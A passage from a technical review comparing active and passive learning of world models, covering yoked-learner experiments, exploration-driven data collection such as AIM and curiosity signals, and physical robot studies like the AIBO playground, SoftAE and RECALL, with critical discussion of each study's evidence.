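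The subtraction follows from Bayes' rule. Let D be the data the learner has trained on and x the candidate example. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the amount by which training on x lowers the total loss on H is exactly

log p(H | D, x) − log p(H | D) = log p(x | D, H) − log p(x | D)

The right-hand side is the learner's current loss on x minus the loss it would have if it had also trained on H. Computing that second loss exactly would require continually retraining the reference model, so Mindermann and colleagues train it only once, on H alone.

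One method scores a large batch of examples at each step and trains on the highest-scoring tenth. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web photographs with many wrong labels, it took 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and ended with an accuracy two points higher. The saving in total computation is smaller, because the scoring takes computation too. If scoring an example takes a third as much as training on it, scoring ten examples for each one used adds the equivalent of more than three training steps, and the total saving is closer to fourfold.

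The experiments used labelled data, but the same score works when the target is a hidden part of the input. The score's main weakness is the reference model. If H contains no whisks, the reference model will predict whisks as badly as the current one does, and the learner will treat them like scrambled pixels.

### An agent that searches the web

An agent that decides what to look up falls between one that filters a fixed collection and one that moves a robot. In *Internet Explorer* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2023), such an agent starts with a small set of unlabelled pictures, for example of cats and dogs, and searches the web for images that would help it represent them well.

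Li and colleagues' agent picks a noun from a list of 146,347, and a language model may add a description, turning "duck" into "baby duck". The agent downloads the first 100 results from an image search and uses contrastive learning to train on them together with older downloads and the target pictures. It then scores each new image by its average similarity to the 15 most similar target pictures and keeps the higher-scoring half in a replay buffer. Li and colleagues chose similarity because an image that is easy to confuse with the target pictures should teach the model the most about telling them apart.

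The scores also determine the next searches. A statistical model uses the results for nouns already tried to estimate how useful untried nouns with similar meanings would be, and it adds a bonus for uncertainty. If "golden retriever" was useful, "labrador retriever" ranks higher. The 250 most promising nouns are used for 80% of the searches, and the rest are used for the other 20%.

An idealised calculation shows why the estimates matter. Suppose 100 related nouns on the list are useful. Random searches would take about 760,000 attempts to find them all, because the last few are as hard to hit as one particular noun. If finding one reveals the rest, the agent needs only about 1,500 attempts. Cats and dogs make up 328 of the nouns. In one run, the agent found its first dog in the second round of searches and its first cat in the fourth.

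In 30 to 40 hours on one graphics processor, the agent made over 10,000 searches and downloaded more than a million images for each target. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the resulting features, next to that of CLIP:

| Target pictures | Before searching | Random searches | Internet Explorer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 39.9% | 39.6% | 54.4% | 57.1% |
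| Flowers | 94.6% | 95.3% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| Everyday objects (VOC 2007) | 58.0% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 86.7% |
| Satellite images | 52.5% | 54.3% | 54.1% | 44.9% |

Choosing the searches helped most with birds, where a random noun almost never leads to a useful picture. It made no difference with satellite images, where every method used special search phrases the researchers had written.

Li and colleagues also tried scoring images by the learner's own loss. On food photographs, with dish names guiding the searches, the loss gave 81.2% and their similarity score gave 84.6%. The images with the highest loss were mostly noisy pictures unrelated to food.

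An agent that searches the web for images is doing active self-supervised learning, but it can't change anything in the world. It can only find pictures that people have already taken and put online, so a perfect filter on a complete copy of the web could supply the same images.

### What a filter cannot supply

Li and colleagues ran the agent on a fixed collection too, which brings it close to an ordinary filter. They built a search engine over part of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images with captions. The table gives the agent's lead over random searching, in percentage points:

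| Target pictures | Searching Google | Searching the fixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | +3.1 | −0.2 |
| Food | +4.2 | +0.7 |
| Pets | +1.7 | +0.8 |

The lead almost disappeared. The fixed collection was much smaller than Google's and had a cruder search engine, so the experiment doesn't show whether the limit was the number of images or the quality of the search. It does suggest that careful selection helps only when the pool contains enough of what the learner needs.

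Choosing only the closest matches to the target also works badly. When Li and colleagues retrieved the LAION images most similar to each target picture, the resulting features scored 2 to 8 points below their agent's on all three targets they tried. They suspect that the retrieved images were too similar to the target pictures to add anything. They describe both methods as using LAION, but the agent's score on flowers is higher than any they report for searching LAION, so part of the gap may come from the agent having a better search engine.

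With enough raw data, though, a filter can do much of what an active learner would. If the operator pushes the cup left 99% of the time, 100,000 recordings include about 1,000 pushes to the right. A filter can keep those and 1,000 of the pushes to the left, which raises the mutual information between the push and its result from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The model then has 2,000 balanced examples without anyone collecting new data. This works if the operator chose directions for reasons that don't affect how the cup moves. If the operator pushed right only when the table was wet, which the camera didn't show, the model will learn the wrong effect for a right push on a dry table, and selecting different recordings from the log can't correct the error.

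A filter can select only from what was recorded. If the operator always pushed left, the recording has no pushes in other directions. It also can't show the underside of a pan that nobody turned over or the inside of a jar that nobody opened. Rare events turn up in recordings eventually, but a filter can't select them until they do, as with the world model that needed a cup-shelving arm to drop something by accident. Recording with many cameras at once can shorten the wait.

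A model can't use recordings to investigate a particular object further. Thousands of videos can teach it that a closed carton may be full or empty, but a robot has to lift a given carton to find out which it is.

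## Active and passive learners compared under controlled conditions

A curious robot arm may learn a better model than an arm that moves at random because it gathered better recordings, or because it could test and correct its own mistakes. Running the two arms side by side, as Zarifis and colleagues did with DySCOVER, can't separate these explanations. Experiments with a yoked learner, also called a tandem learner, test whether only the recordings matter by training a second model on a copy of them, without moving a robot. If only the recordings matter, the second model should do as well as the first.

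### Two players, one set of games

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired two game-playing agents, an idea they took from Held and Hein's 1963 experiment on animal vision. The active agent played an Atari game, and the passive agent did not control the play. Their networks had the same design but different random starting weights, and both trained on the same batches of examples in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from the data that had been enough for the active agent.

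Each agent's network estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each available action, rather than predicting camera frames. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The two networks' estimates tended to agree for actions the active agent usually took, but agreed much less for the others. After 100 million steps, the networks gave their highest estimates to different actions in more than 75% of situations.

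Suppose a robot arm can nudge a cup, which has a value of 0.8, or shove it, which has a value of 0.3. Once the active agent has learned to nudge, its replay buffer soon contains hardly any shoves. Training on nudges can still change a network's estimate for shoving, because the same weights produce both estimates. If the active agent's estimate for shoving rises to 0.9, the agent shoves the cup, sees it fall and lowers the estimate. The passive agent learns only from the active agent's buffer, so if its own estimate rises to 0.9, it has almost no data to correct the error and will shove every cup when it controls the arm.

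Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the passive agent scored lower because it learned from its own estimates. The training target for each action includes the network's estimate of later rewards, so small errors can compound. When the researchers trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets, it stopped overestimating, but the gap in scores narrowed only a little.

Changing the data had more effect. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent came closer to its partner's score. Having the game sometimes ignore a command and repeat the previous one did not help, since this adds no new actions to the recordings. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

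The gap between the two agents also depended on how freely the network could generalise. A passive agent that used all but the last layer of the active agent's network, and trained only the last layer itself, played as well as the active agent. The gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones, at least on simple control problems.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The active agent then stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the recorded play. In all but the easiest games, the copy's play deteriorated rapidly, even though its training data came from its own original policy. The same happened when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with plain regression on the rewards that had followed each recorded action. The copy learned to predict those rewards accurately, but it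 developed errors in its estimates for unusual actions and chose actions based on those estimates.

Finally, both agents played, and the passive agent's training data included some of its own games. When its own games made up 10% to 20% of that data, the gap shrank substantially, and when they made up half, it disappeared.

These experiments tested the agents by having them play the game. A small error changes what the passive agent does and leads it into situations its partner never recorded, where its errors are larger. A model that only has to predict a fixed set of recordings doesn't face this problem, so the result is stronger evidence about learning to act than about self-supervised learning.

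### Thirty-one tasks with a world model

A world model might be expected to suffer less, because a cup falls the same way whoever pushed it. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple arcade games. The agents used DreamerV3, which learns a world model from experience and trains its policy entirely on sequences that the model generates. The researchers ran about 2,000 experiments, with three random seeds for most comparisons.

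The active agent collected a million steps per task while pursuing the task's reward. The tandem and passive agents both began with different weights from the active agent's. The tandem agent trained on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order. The passive agent could draw on the active agent's whole buffer from the start, including the successful attempts that the active agent made only late in training.

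Both offline agents generally scored lower than the active agent, and the gap was usually larger for the tandem agent. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first, for instance when a simulated four-legged robot had to run, because it saw good examples immediately. Its scores then varied more between runs or fell as training continued.

Chen and colleagues traced the failure in a small maze, where the agent steers a ball to a goal in the opposite corner. Only the active agent got there. The median position on its route had appeared 650 times in the buffer, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. The researchers explain the difference as a cycle:

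1. The world model has errors in places that the data barely cover.
2. The policy trains inside the model, so it learns to exploit any error that promises a high reward.
3. An active agent goes to such a place, finds no reward there and adds the experience to its buffer. An offline agent can't do this, so the error remains and the policy keeps training on it.
4. When the offline agent finally acts, its policy takes it somewhere unfamiliar. The world model misreads the scene, the policy chooses badly on the basis of that reading, and the agent ends up somewhere stranger still.

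At one point, the passive agent's world model showed the ball close to the goal while the real ball was far away in an unfamiliar part of the maze. The agents sometimes returned to familiar parts by accident, but their policies soon led them away again.

The researchers also gave a tandem agent the active agent's own world model at every step of training, so that only the policies differed. The tandem agent's performance loss was then minimal when a one-legged robot had to hop, but still considerable for the four-legged robot. Some of the loss therefore comes from the policy. Even an accurate model has errors, and each new policy exploits different ones.

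To test the effect of expert data, Chen and colleagues split the active agent's buffer in half and treated the second half, recorded after the agent had become competent, as expert data. A passive agent trained on this half did worse than one trained on a mixture of the same size from both halves. The expert-trained agent's world model also had a much higher error on that agent's own attempts, and the error tended to grow. The mixture included early, clumsy attempts, from which the model could learn what happens off the best route. The maze was an exception. The active agent had mastered it so early that the second half mostly repeated one route, so mixing in that half reduced the variety, and a passive agent trained on the first half alone did better than one trained on the mixture.

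### When the passive learner catches up

The passive agents in those experiments learned from data collected by an agent pursuing a task. Chen and colleagues then had the active agent explore with Plan2Explore, which seeks out situations where the predictions of several models differ, while training a separate policy for the task. The passive agents generally did better on this data than the agents that had collected it, and in some tasks they matched an active agent that had pursued the task throughout. Tandem agents did about as well as the collectors in most cases.

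This is the strongest sign in the study that a second learner can get most of the benefit of another agent's exploration. But the collecting agent had lost much of its usual advantage, because the policy being tested had never chosen any of the data. Corrections could reach that policy only through the world model it shared with the exploring policy.

Exploratory data didn't solve every task either. On the running four-legged robot and on picking up and placing an object, agents trained on purely exploratory data scored well below those trained on task data. In a reaching task where reward was rare, the passive agent did much worse than the collector, probably because so few of the recordings were relevant to the goal. Mixing the task reward with a reward for disagreement helped. Equal weights worked best for the running robot, while putting 90% of the weight on disagreement worked best for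 the maze and the pick-and-place task.

An earlier benchmark, ExORL, had suggested that exploration produces reusable data. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let agents explore with simulated bodies for a million steps with no task, using eight exploration methods and random movement. They then labelled each recorded step with the reward it would have earned on a given task and trained a new policy on the labelled data without further interaction, so the same recordings could be relabelled for many tasks.

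An experiment with a simulated two-legged walker compared exploratory data with the buffer of an agent that had learned to stand up. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average over standing, walking, running and flipping. In a separate comparison, a dataset that was one quarter exploratory and three quarters task-specific gave nearly the same results on new tasks as a fully exploratory one.

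An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with no safeguards for learning from fixed data, usually beat the specialised ones here. In the Atari results, by contrast, an ordinary algorithm collapsed on fixed data. The most likely reason for the difference is that exploratory recordings show the results of many more actions, so the network makes fewer wrong estimates about actions missing from the data. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different algorithms and very different tasks.

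More exploration was not always better. On a task where a simulated Jaco robot arm had to reach a target, random movement beat all eight exploration methods. Those methods kept the arm in positions outside the workspace, while random movement kept its hand near the starting point, where the targets were. Yarats and colleagues trained no world models, so their benchmark shows that exploratory data are good for learning behaviour, but not how well the data would train a predictor.

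### How much of its own experience a learner needs

If a passive agent fails because its data never includes its own mistakes, a small amount of its own experience might be enough to fix the problem. Chen and colleagues gave the passive agent the whole task-driven buffer and let it add 2,000 steps of its own at regular intervals. When these steps made up 10% of the buffer, the agent matched the active agent's performance. With only 1%, training became unstable on some tasks, and the agent sometimes did worse than with none.

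They then used the agent's errors to decide when it should collect more data. Every 5,000 steps, they divided the world model's loss on the agent's latest attempts by its loss on recordings from the buffer. A ratio well above 1 means the agent is visiting places the model hasn't learned. Whenever the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. A steady source of noise, such as a television in every scene, would raise both losses and push the ratio towards 1, so it is less likely to trigger collection than it would be under a test based on raw prediction error.

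On average, the agent added 5.67% to its buffer and performed about as well as the agent that always added 10%. The amount varied from nothing on two of the 31 tasks to 20% on one of the reaching tasks.

However, the 6% figure leaves out the steps used for checks. Each check used four test episodes. With 500-step episodes, checking every 5,000 steps takes about 400,000 steps over a full run, roughly seven times the 57,000 that entered the buffer. Chen and colleagues point out that the checks could be less frequent and that a test requiring no interaction would be better. A physical robot would need one of these changes to achieve the full saving.

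### Choosing actions whose effects show

The passive agents in these studies received data from agents that were chasing rewards or disagreement. Bateman and colleagues designed a collector for a different purpose, which was to make a dataset from which any world model could learn what actions do. Their theorem says that the data set a ceiling on this, and their algorithm, Action Influence Maximization or AIM, tries to raise it. For a transition from state s through action a to state s′, the reward is

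r = [ log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) ] + [ log ρ(s) − log d(s) ]

Here β(a | s) is how often the recordings so far contain action a in state s. The term q(a | s, s′) is the probability that the action was a, given state s and what happened next, so it is high when the result reveals the action. The function d(s) is how common the state is in the recordings, and ρ(s) is how common it will be when people use the model.

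Consider an arm whose recordings show it pushing a cup left 99% of the time. In bits, the first bracket works out as follows:

| Push | Share of recorded pushes, β | Probability given the result, q | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, cup moves left | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Right, cup moves right | 0.01 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Right, cup is glued down | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Right, once both pushes are equally common | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

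The arm's reward is highest for rare pushes that have a visible effect. A rare push on a glued cup gets no reward, because the result doesn't show which way the arm pushed. Averaged over the original recordings, the first bracketed term is 0.08 bits, which equals the theorem's upper bound for that dataset. As right pushes accumulate, their reward falls to one bit, the same as for left pushes, and the arm no longer has a reason to prefer either.

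The second bracket steers the arm towards states that are underrepresented in the recordings. If a cup is at the table's edge in 0.1% of the recordings but in 1% of the situations in which people will use the model, the bracket adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Usually nobody knows ρ in advance. Bateman and colleagues assumed that all states were equally likely, which turns the bracket into a plain bonus for rare states.

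The researchers estimated q, β and d with generative models trained on the recordings, and put the two bracketed terms on a common scale because the probabilities of images vary far more than those of actions. They then trained the collector's policy on the recordings with these rewards, under a rule that kept it close to behaviour already in the data. Otherwise, the policy would have moved toward high rewards outside the arm's workspace, much as the curiosity-driven Jaco arms did. The arm collected 100 episodes, the researchers refitted the models, and the cycle repeated.

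A second theorem shows that an update of this kind raises the mutual information in the data if the robot can be placed in any state. In practice, the robot has to travel from state to state, and there is no guarantee for that case.

### Five hundred episodes against three hundred thousand

The main test was Push-T, in which a simulated arm slides a T-shaped block onto a target. Bateman and colleagues added 500 episodes from AIM to about 3,000 expert episodes and trained a world model from scratch on the combined data. They then used the model to predict ten steps of video of a weak policy controlling the arm. They measured controllability as the share of pixels around the tip of the arm that the model predicted correctly. On this measure, the model matched one trained on 300,000 expert episodes, about 85 times as many.

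Random movement and four published exploration methods, including curiosity based on prediction error, levelled off or got worse as they collected more episodes. The researchers suspect that these methods produced isolated clusters of experience far from the expert's, while AIM extended the expert's data outwards.

The advantage was smaller on recordings of a policy that pushed the block away from the target, which the expert never does. On these recordings, AIM's 500 episodes brought the model close to one trained on 19,000 expert episodes. In the four-room maze, AIM's results approached those of random actions from random starting positions as it gathered more data, but did not beat them.

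A second set of tests used sharper images and predictions 33 steps long. The table gives the share of pixels predicted correctly around the arm's tip and the block:

| Training episodes | Weak policy: arm | Weak policy: block | Push-away: arm | Push-away: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
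| 3,000 expert + 500 prediction-error curiosity | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.276 |

AIM's large lead is in predicting the arm. For predicting the block, its 500 episodes were about as useful as 500 from prediction-error curiosity on the weak policy's recordings, and less useful on the push-away recordings. The curiosity method was also at a disadvantage on the arm, because its reward counted only surprising movements of the block.

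The recovery episodes came from a policy that alternated between wandering at random and returning to the expert's behaviour. The policy followed a fixed rule and had no estimate of what a model lacked, yet 3,000 of its episodes beat or nearly matched 300,000 expert episodes in every column. Much of the 85-fold saving therefore reflects how uninformative the expert episodes were. AIM's episodes still helped a good deal, as adding 500 of them improved the model trained on recovery data from 0.315 to 0.511 on the arm in the weak policy's recordings.

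It is less clear that the reward formula produced the gain. When the researchers dropped either bracket from the reward, the combined score for arm and block on the weak policy's recordings barely changed (0.344 and 0.340, compared with 0.344 for the full method). It rose to 0.379 when they fitted the reward once and never updated it. All these versions searched cautiously for something rare or informative near the expert's behaviour, which may account for most of the gain.

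Twenty people also compared pairs of predicted videos with the real ones and preferred the model trained with AIM's data to the one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. Bateman and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so their error margins don't include the variation between training runs. All the experiments took place in simulation.

### Collecting where the model is likely to fail

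AIM does not use the world model it is meant to improve. By contrast, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, used a large world model's signs of failure to guide the search. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with actions and rewards recorded, then pretrained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten as unfamiliar ones.

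The model compresses each frame into a short code, predicts the next code from the action, and decodes the result into an image. It can fail at each stage. It may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. It may ignore the action and predict whatever usually happens. Over several steps, it may also predict impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

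Hansen and Wang devised three warning signals that require no labels and no extra training:

- **Round-trip error:** decode the predicted code into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the code has moved.
- **Instability:** the model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps, so measure how much its guess at the final result shifts between steps.
- **Variance:** start from different random noise and measure how much the predictions differ.

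Each of the three signals was divided by how much the scene normally changes, because busy scenes raise all of them. On 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how badly the model predicted the clip.

Any of the three could serve as a curiosity reward, but the collection experiment used only the round-trip error. At each point, the model imagined many action sequences 32 steps long, and the agent carried out the first half of the one with the highest expected error before planning again. It collected 50 episodes for each of the ten new tasks and for ten familiar ones. The researchers did the same with other collectors, including people who played freely with a keyboard, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. They then used each copy to plan actions and scored the results from 0 to 1:

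| Source of the 50 episodes per task | New tasks | Familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity (round-trip error) | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All five combined | 0.390 | 0.308 |

On the new tasks, the model scored 90% as high with data collected by curiosity as with data from human play or experts. But the pretrained model already scored 0.276 with no new data, so curiosity produced about 57% as much improvement as human play. Random data made the model worse at the new tasks than no new data.

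Each score averages only three episodes per task, and the paper gives no error margins. On the familiar tasks, all five sources together gave a lower score than each of four sources did alone, despite providing five times as much data. Differences of a few hundredths may therefore be noise, and so may part of curiosity's gain.

Results on the prediction tests, which suit a self-supervised learner better, depended heavily on who had made the test recordings. On expert recordings, the curious model scored 2.66 decibels (a logarithmic measure of image accuracy) above a baseline that repeats the last frame, compared with 2.64 for the model trained on expert data and 2.20 for the one trained on human play. On recordings of human play, the model trained on human play scored 5.58, far above the curious model's 3.35, and even the model trained on random data did slightly better than the curious one,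 at 3.59.

Hansen and Wang also improved the model without collecting new data, by training it further with every task sampled equally often. They did this because the 20 tasks with the most footage, mainly Atari games, had supplied 26% of the original frames and the 20 with the least only 0.7%. Across the 200 familiar tasks, the further training improved multi-step predictions by 0.88 decibels over the base model and made the model more sensitive to actions.

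### What a second learner can inherit

Data with better coverage can be reused to train other models. In the AIM experiment, every world model was a passive learner, trained from scratch on a finished dataset. Bateman and colleagues chose the 500 extra episodes to complement expert demonstrations, but adding them to the recovery episodes also raised the combined score for arm and block by 36%. They argue that an example's usefulness depends mostly on the data rather than the model, since examples that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Someone still has to move a robot to collect such episodes, but only once.

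Correcting one's own errors can't be passed on in the same way, because each learner's errors take it to different places. Learners need this correction most when a policy or planner acts on the model's predictions. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to find mistakes that make a bad action look good. In these studies, the learner's own share of the data could be small, about 6% to 10% for agents with a world model and up to half for the Atari players. Broad exploratory data reduced the need further. The remaining reason to keep interacting is that the errors change as the model trains. *OnlineWM* starts from the observation that a model's errors in following actions vary with the scene, the action and the stage of training, so a fixed dataset can't cover them as they change.

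A model that only has to predict should benefit much less from correcting its own errors. Chen and colleagues note that in ordinary supervised learning, networks with different starting weights usually perform about equally well after training on the same data. None of these studies trained a second world model on the data a curious one had chosen and then tested both on identical recordings. Chen's team tested each agent's world model on that agent's own attempts, so the tests differed. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the same model whose errors had guided the search. Training a yoked copy with different starting weights on those 50 episodes per task would show how much of the gain was specific to the model that chose them.

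## Robots that collect their own experience

Most of the comparisons between chosen and unchosen data described so far ran in simulation, where a program can put a cup back on the table instantly and motors don't wear out. A physical robot may need a second or more for each action, and someone has to put back whatever it knocks over.

### A robot dog on a play mat

For their playground experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with several toys. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. Five numbers defined an action: two for the head, two for the strength and angle of the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three on/off sensors detected whether the robot saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it.

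The robot learned to predict these three readings from its actions. It usually chose the kind of action for which its prediction error had recently fallen fastest, but roughly a third of the time it chose at random. Nobody told it that a bite works only when a toy is straight ahead, or that it has to face a toy to detect it swinging. Each action took about a second, and a run lasted nearly a day.

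In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the robot at first did everything equally often and almost never managed to bite or bash a toy. It then concentrated on one activity after another:

1. It stopped biting and bashing and only turned its head.
2. It bit in all directions, whether or not a toy was there.
3. It bashed in all directions.
4. It moved its head around one of the toys, so that the toy kept leaving and re-entering its view.
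5. It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully, and came back to this a little later.
6. It bashed the toy that could swing, often successfully.

Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded a successful bite. The run shows that a reward for learning progress can keep a physical robot practising for hours and move it on to harder activities. But the engineers' design strongly influenced the order. The robot had to choose two numbers to turn its head, three to bite and four to bash, and it took up the activities in that sequence. The engineers also made sure every toy came to rest before the next action, so each result depended only on what the robot had just done.

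Other runs on the real robot differed in the details. To find out how much, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a model of the mat on several thousand recorded actions and used it to simulate the experiment 200 times. The full sequence of looking, then misdirected biting and bashing, then accurate biting and bashing appeared in 34% of these runs. All 200 runs included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included one of successful bashing.

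Oudeyer and colleagues reported no random run on the real robot, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot learned more than it would have from random actions. They argued that random actions would mostly achieve nothing on the mat, which is plausible. They did compare the two methods in a simulation, where a wheeled robot made sounds near a toy. Some frequencies made the toy move at random, some made it jump to the robot, and some made it stop, so that its distance depended on how the robot drove. Over 100 runs, the robot's error on the stopping frequencies levelled off about 2.6 times sooner when it chose actions by learning progress than when it acted at random. Random actions gave lower error at first, because a third of the random sounds made the toy stop, while the robot using learning progress was still practising the easier frequencies that made the toy jump to it.

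### Learning to see by touching

Nine years later, Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016), in *The Curious Robot*, used a robot's handling of objects to train a vision network. Their Baxter robot had a two-fingered gripper and a pressure sensor on one finger. The network learned four tasks at once:

- from a picture of part of an object, predict at which of 18 angles a grasp would succeed;
- from pictures taken before and after a push, work out where the push started and ended;
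- from a picture, predict how the pressure rises when the finger presses down on the object;
- give similar features to two pictures from the same interaction and different features to pictures from different ones.

The training data included 40,287 grasps, 5,472 pushes and 1,372 touches. Another 84,430 examples were pairs of pictures the robot had taken while grasping and pushing, so nearly two thirds of the training set required no extra movement.

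A program drew the start and end points of each push at random, favouring pushes towards the middle of the table, and drew a random point on the object for each touch. The grasps came from a dataset the group had collected for an earlier project. Despite the paper's title, curiosity therefore played no part, and what was difficult for the vision network had no influence on what the robot touched next.

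The trained network classified photographs better than one that had learned without outside data. When searching for another picture of the same object, it gave a correct top answer 3% more often than a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. These comparisons support the idea that handling objects produces useful training data, but they don't separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of having more pictures of those objects.

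In *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), Agrawal and colleagues studied how a robot could learn an intuitive physics of objects from its own pokes. Du and colleagues point out that these pokes were randomly generated too, and that the interactions in Pinto and colleagues' study were manually designed. The robots in both projects generated their own data, but no learner chose which data to collect. Zarifis and colleagues did let a vision model's errors steer a robot arm in DySCOVER, but it has run only in simulation.

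### Why more random actions did not help

In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) tested active exploration on soft robots, whose flexible bodies are hard to describe with equations. Like Plan2Explore, their method, SoftAE, plans several steps ahead to find actions whose outcomes an ensemble of networks predicts differently. SoftAE also plans optimistically, using whichever of the outcomes plausible under the ensemble would lead the robot to the most informative states. After exploring, the robot uses the learned model to plan for tasks it has never practised.

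The main baseline drew a new random action at every step. On a simulated soft arm, Zheng and colleagues gave this baseline 500 episodes and SoftAE 100. The baseline eventually outperformed SoftAE on a target near the arm's resting position, but its performance levelled off well below SoftAE's on a target near the edge of the arm's reach.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the arm's springiness. Independent random forces tend to cancel out, and the arm returns towards rest before it can travel far. Bending it a long way takes many steps of pushing in a consistent direction, which independent forces almost never produce.

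A simplified arm shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that at each step the arm springs back by a tenth of its displacement, and that each command moves it by anything from −1 to 1 unit. A steady command of 1 would take it out to 10 units. Under independent random commands, its position has a standard deviation of about 1.3 units around rest. A target at 8 units is then about six standard deviations away, so even five times as many random attempts would be very unlikely to reach it.

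By the same arithmetic, a stronger baseline would be to have the simplified arm hold each random command for 20 steps before drawing another, which would take it past the target on about one hold in twenty. Zheng and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Their result shows that independent random commands fail, but it does not show how much of SoftAE's advantage on this task comes from persistence and how much from choosing informative places. Persistence alone would probably not be enough for their simulated fish and leg, which have to coordinate several joints or muscles to swim or hop. Models trained on random data failed on four of the six tasks for those robots.

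The hardware experiment used a silicone arm that bends when air fills its six chambers. Zheng and colleagues compared SoftAE with random pressure changes and with a method that had practised reaching one nearby target, in three runs each. All three methods reached the nearby target about equally well, and SoftAE did best on a distant one. Over 20 randomly placed targets, SoftAE's tip error averaged 2 mm and was at most 4.7 mm, compared with a maximum of 49.4 mm for the method that had practised one target. Random pressure changes worked reasonably well for close targets but less consistently for others.

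Three runs is a small sample, although the pattern matches the simulations. The arm also had an easier learning problem than a robot in a kitchen would. Motion-capture markers and pressure readings described its state in 32 numbers, so the model didn't have to learn to interpret images, and the tasks were to reach points and trace shapes without moving any objects.

### Asking for help at the right moment

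A robot can also choose the situations in which it needs instruction. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this in *RECALL* with π0-FAST, a large policy that turns camera images and a written command into movements. They ran all the experiments in simulation, on ten manipulation tasks. The policy was trained by imitation, so it learned to predict an expert's next movement rather than its own next observation.

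While the policy attempted a task, a separate predictor monitored the policy's uncertainty about its movements and marked the first moment when the policy probably needed help. The researchers reset the simulator to that moment, and an expert recorded a recovery from there to the end of the task. In the passive comparison, the expert recorded the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks, each starting from the beginning. The researchers mixed each set of new demonstrations with the original training data.

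With the recoveries, the policy succeeded in 72.4% of 500 attempts, compared with 60.2% with the passive demonstrations and 59.8% for the original policy. These are the best results from each training run, and the researchers tested the recovery run at 20 checkpoints but the passive run at seven. At the seven checkpoints both runs share, the average gap was about 8 percentage points instead of 12, and at one of them there was no gap.

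The gain also depended on recalculating the averages, taken from the training data, that robot policies use to rescale their inputs and outputs. When Karli and Fitzgerald kept the original averages, the policy succeeded 61.6% of the time with recoveries and 60.6% with passive demonstrations, which is no meaningful difference. Training on the recoveries without the old data gave only 28.4%, because the policy forgot tasks it had already learned.

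RECALL is good evidence that an expert can use a learner's uncertainty to see where a demonstration would help. This fits with the experiments on yoked learners, in which a small amount of data from the learner's own mistakes helped a lot. But the robot did not act in order to learn, and the expert showed it what to do.

### Robots that learn from other people's recordings

The strongest competitors to self-directed robots learn mostly from video and from recordings of other robots. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Assran and colleagues first trained a network on the video. They then kept its weights fixed and used the robot recordings to train a smaller, 300-million-parameter network to predict how the scene would change after an action.

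To move a real arm, the system receives pictures of intermediate goals and searches for actions whose predicted results resemble them. Predicting features is much faster than generating images. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports a planning time of about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates pixels. In the pick-and-place tests on real arms, both the objects and the laboratories were new to the model.

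In October 2026, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) extended this approach to 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, more than a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2 had used. The data combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The actions came from people operating robots by remote control or from existing policies. The new models used an updated version of the fixed vision network and ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

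On a real Franka arm, the planner received a single photograph of the finished scene. The table gives the success rates of the two largest models next to those of two policies that follow written instructions:

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
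| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

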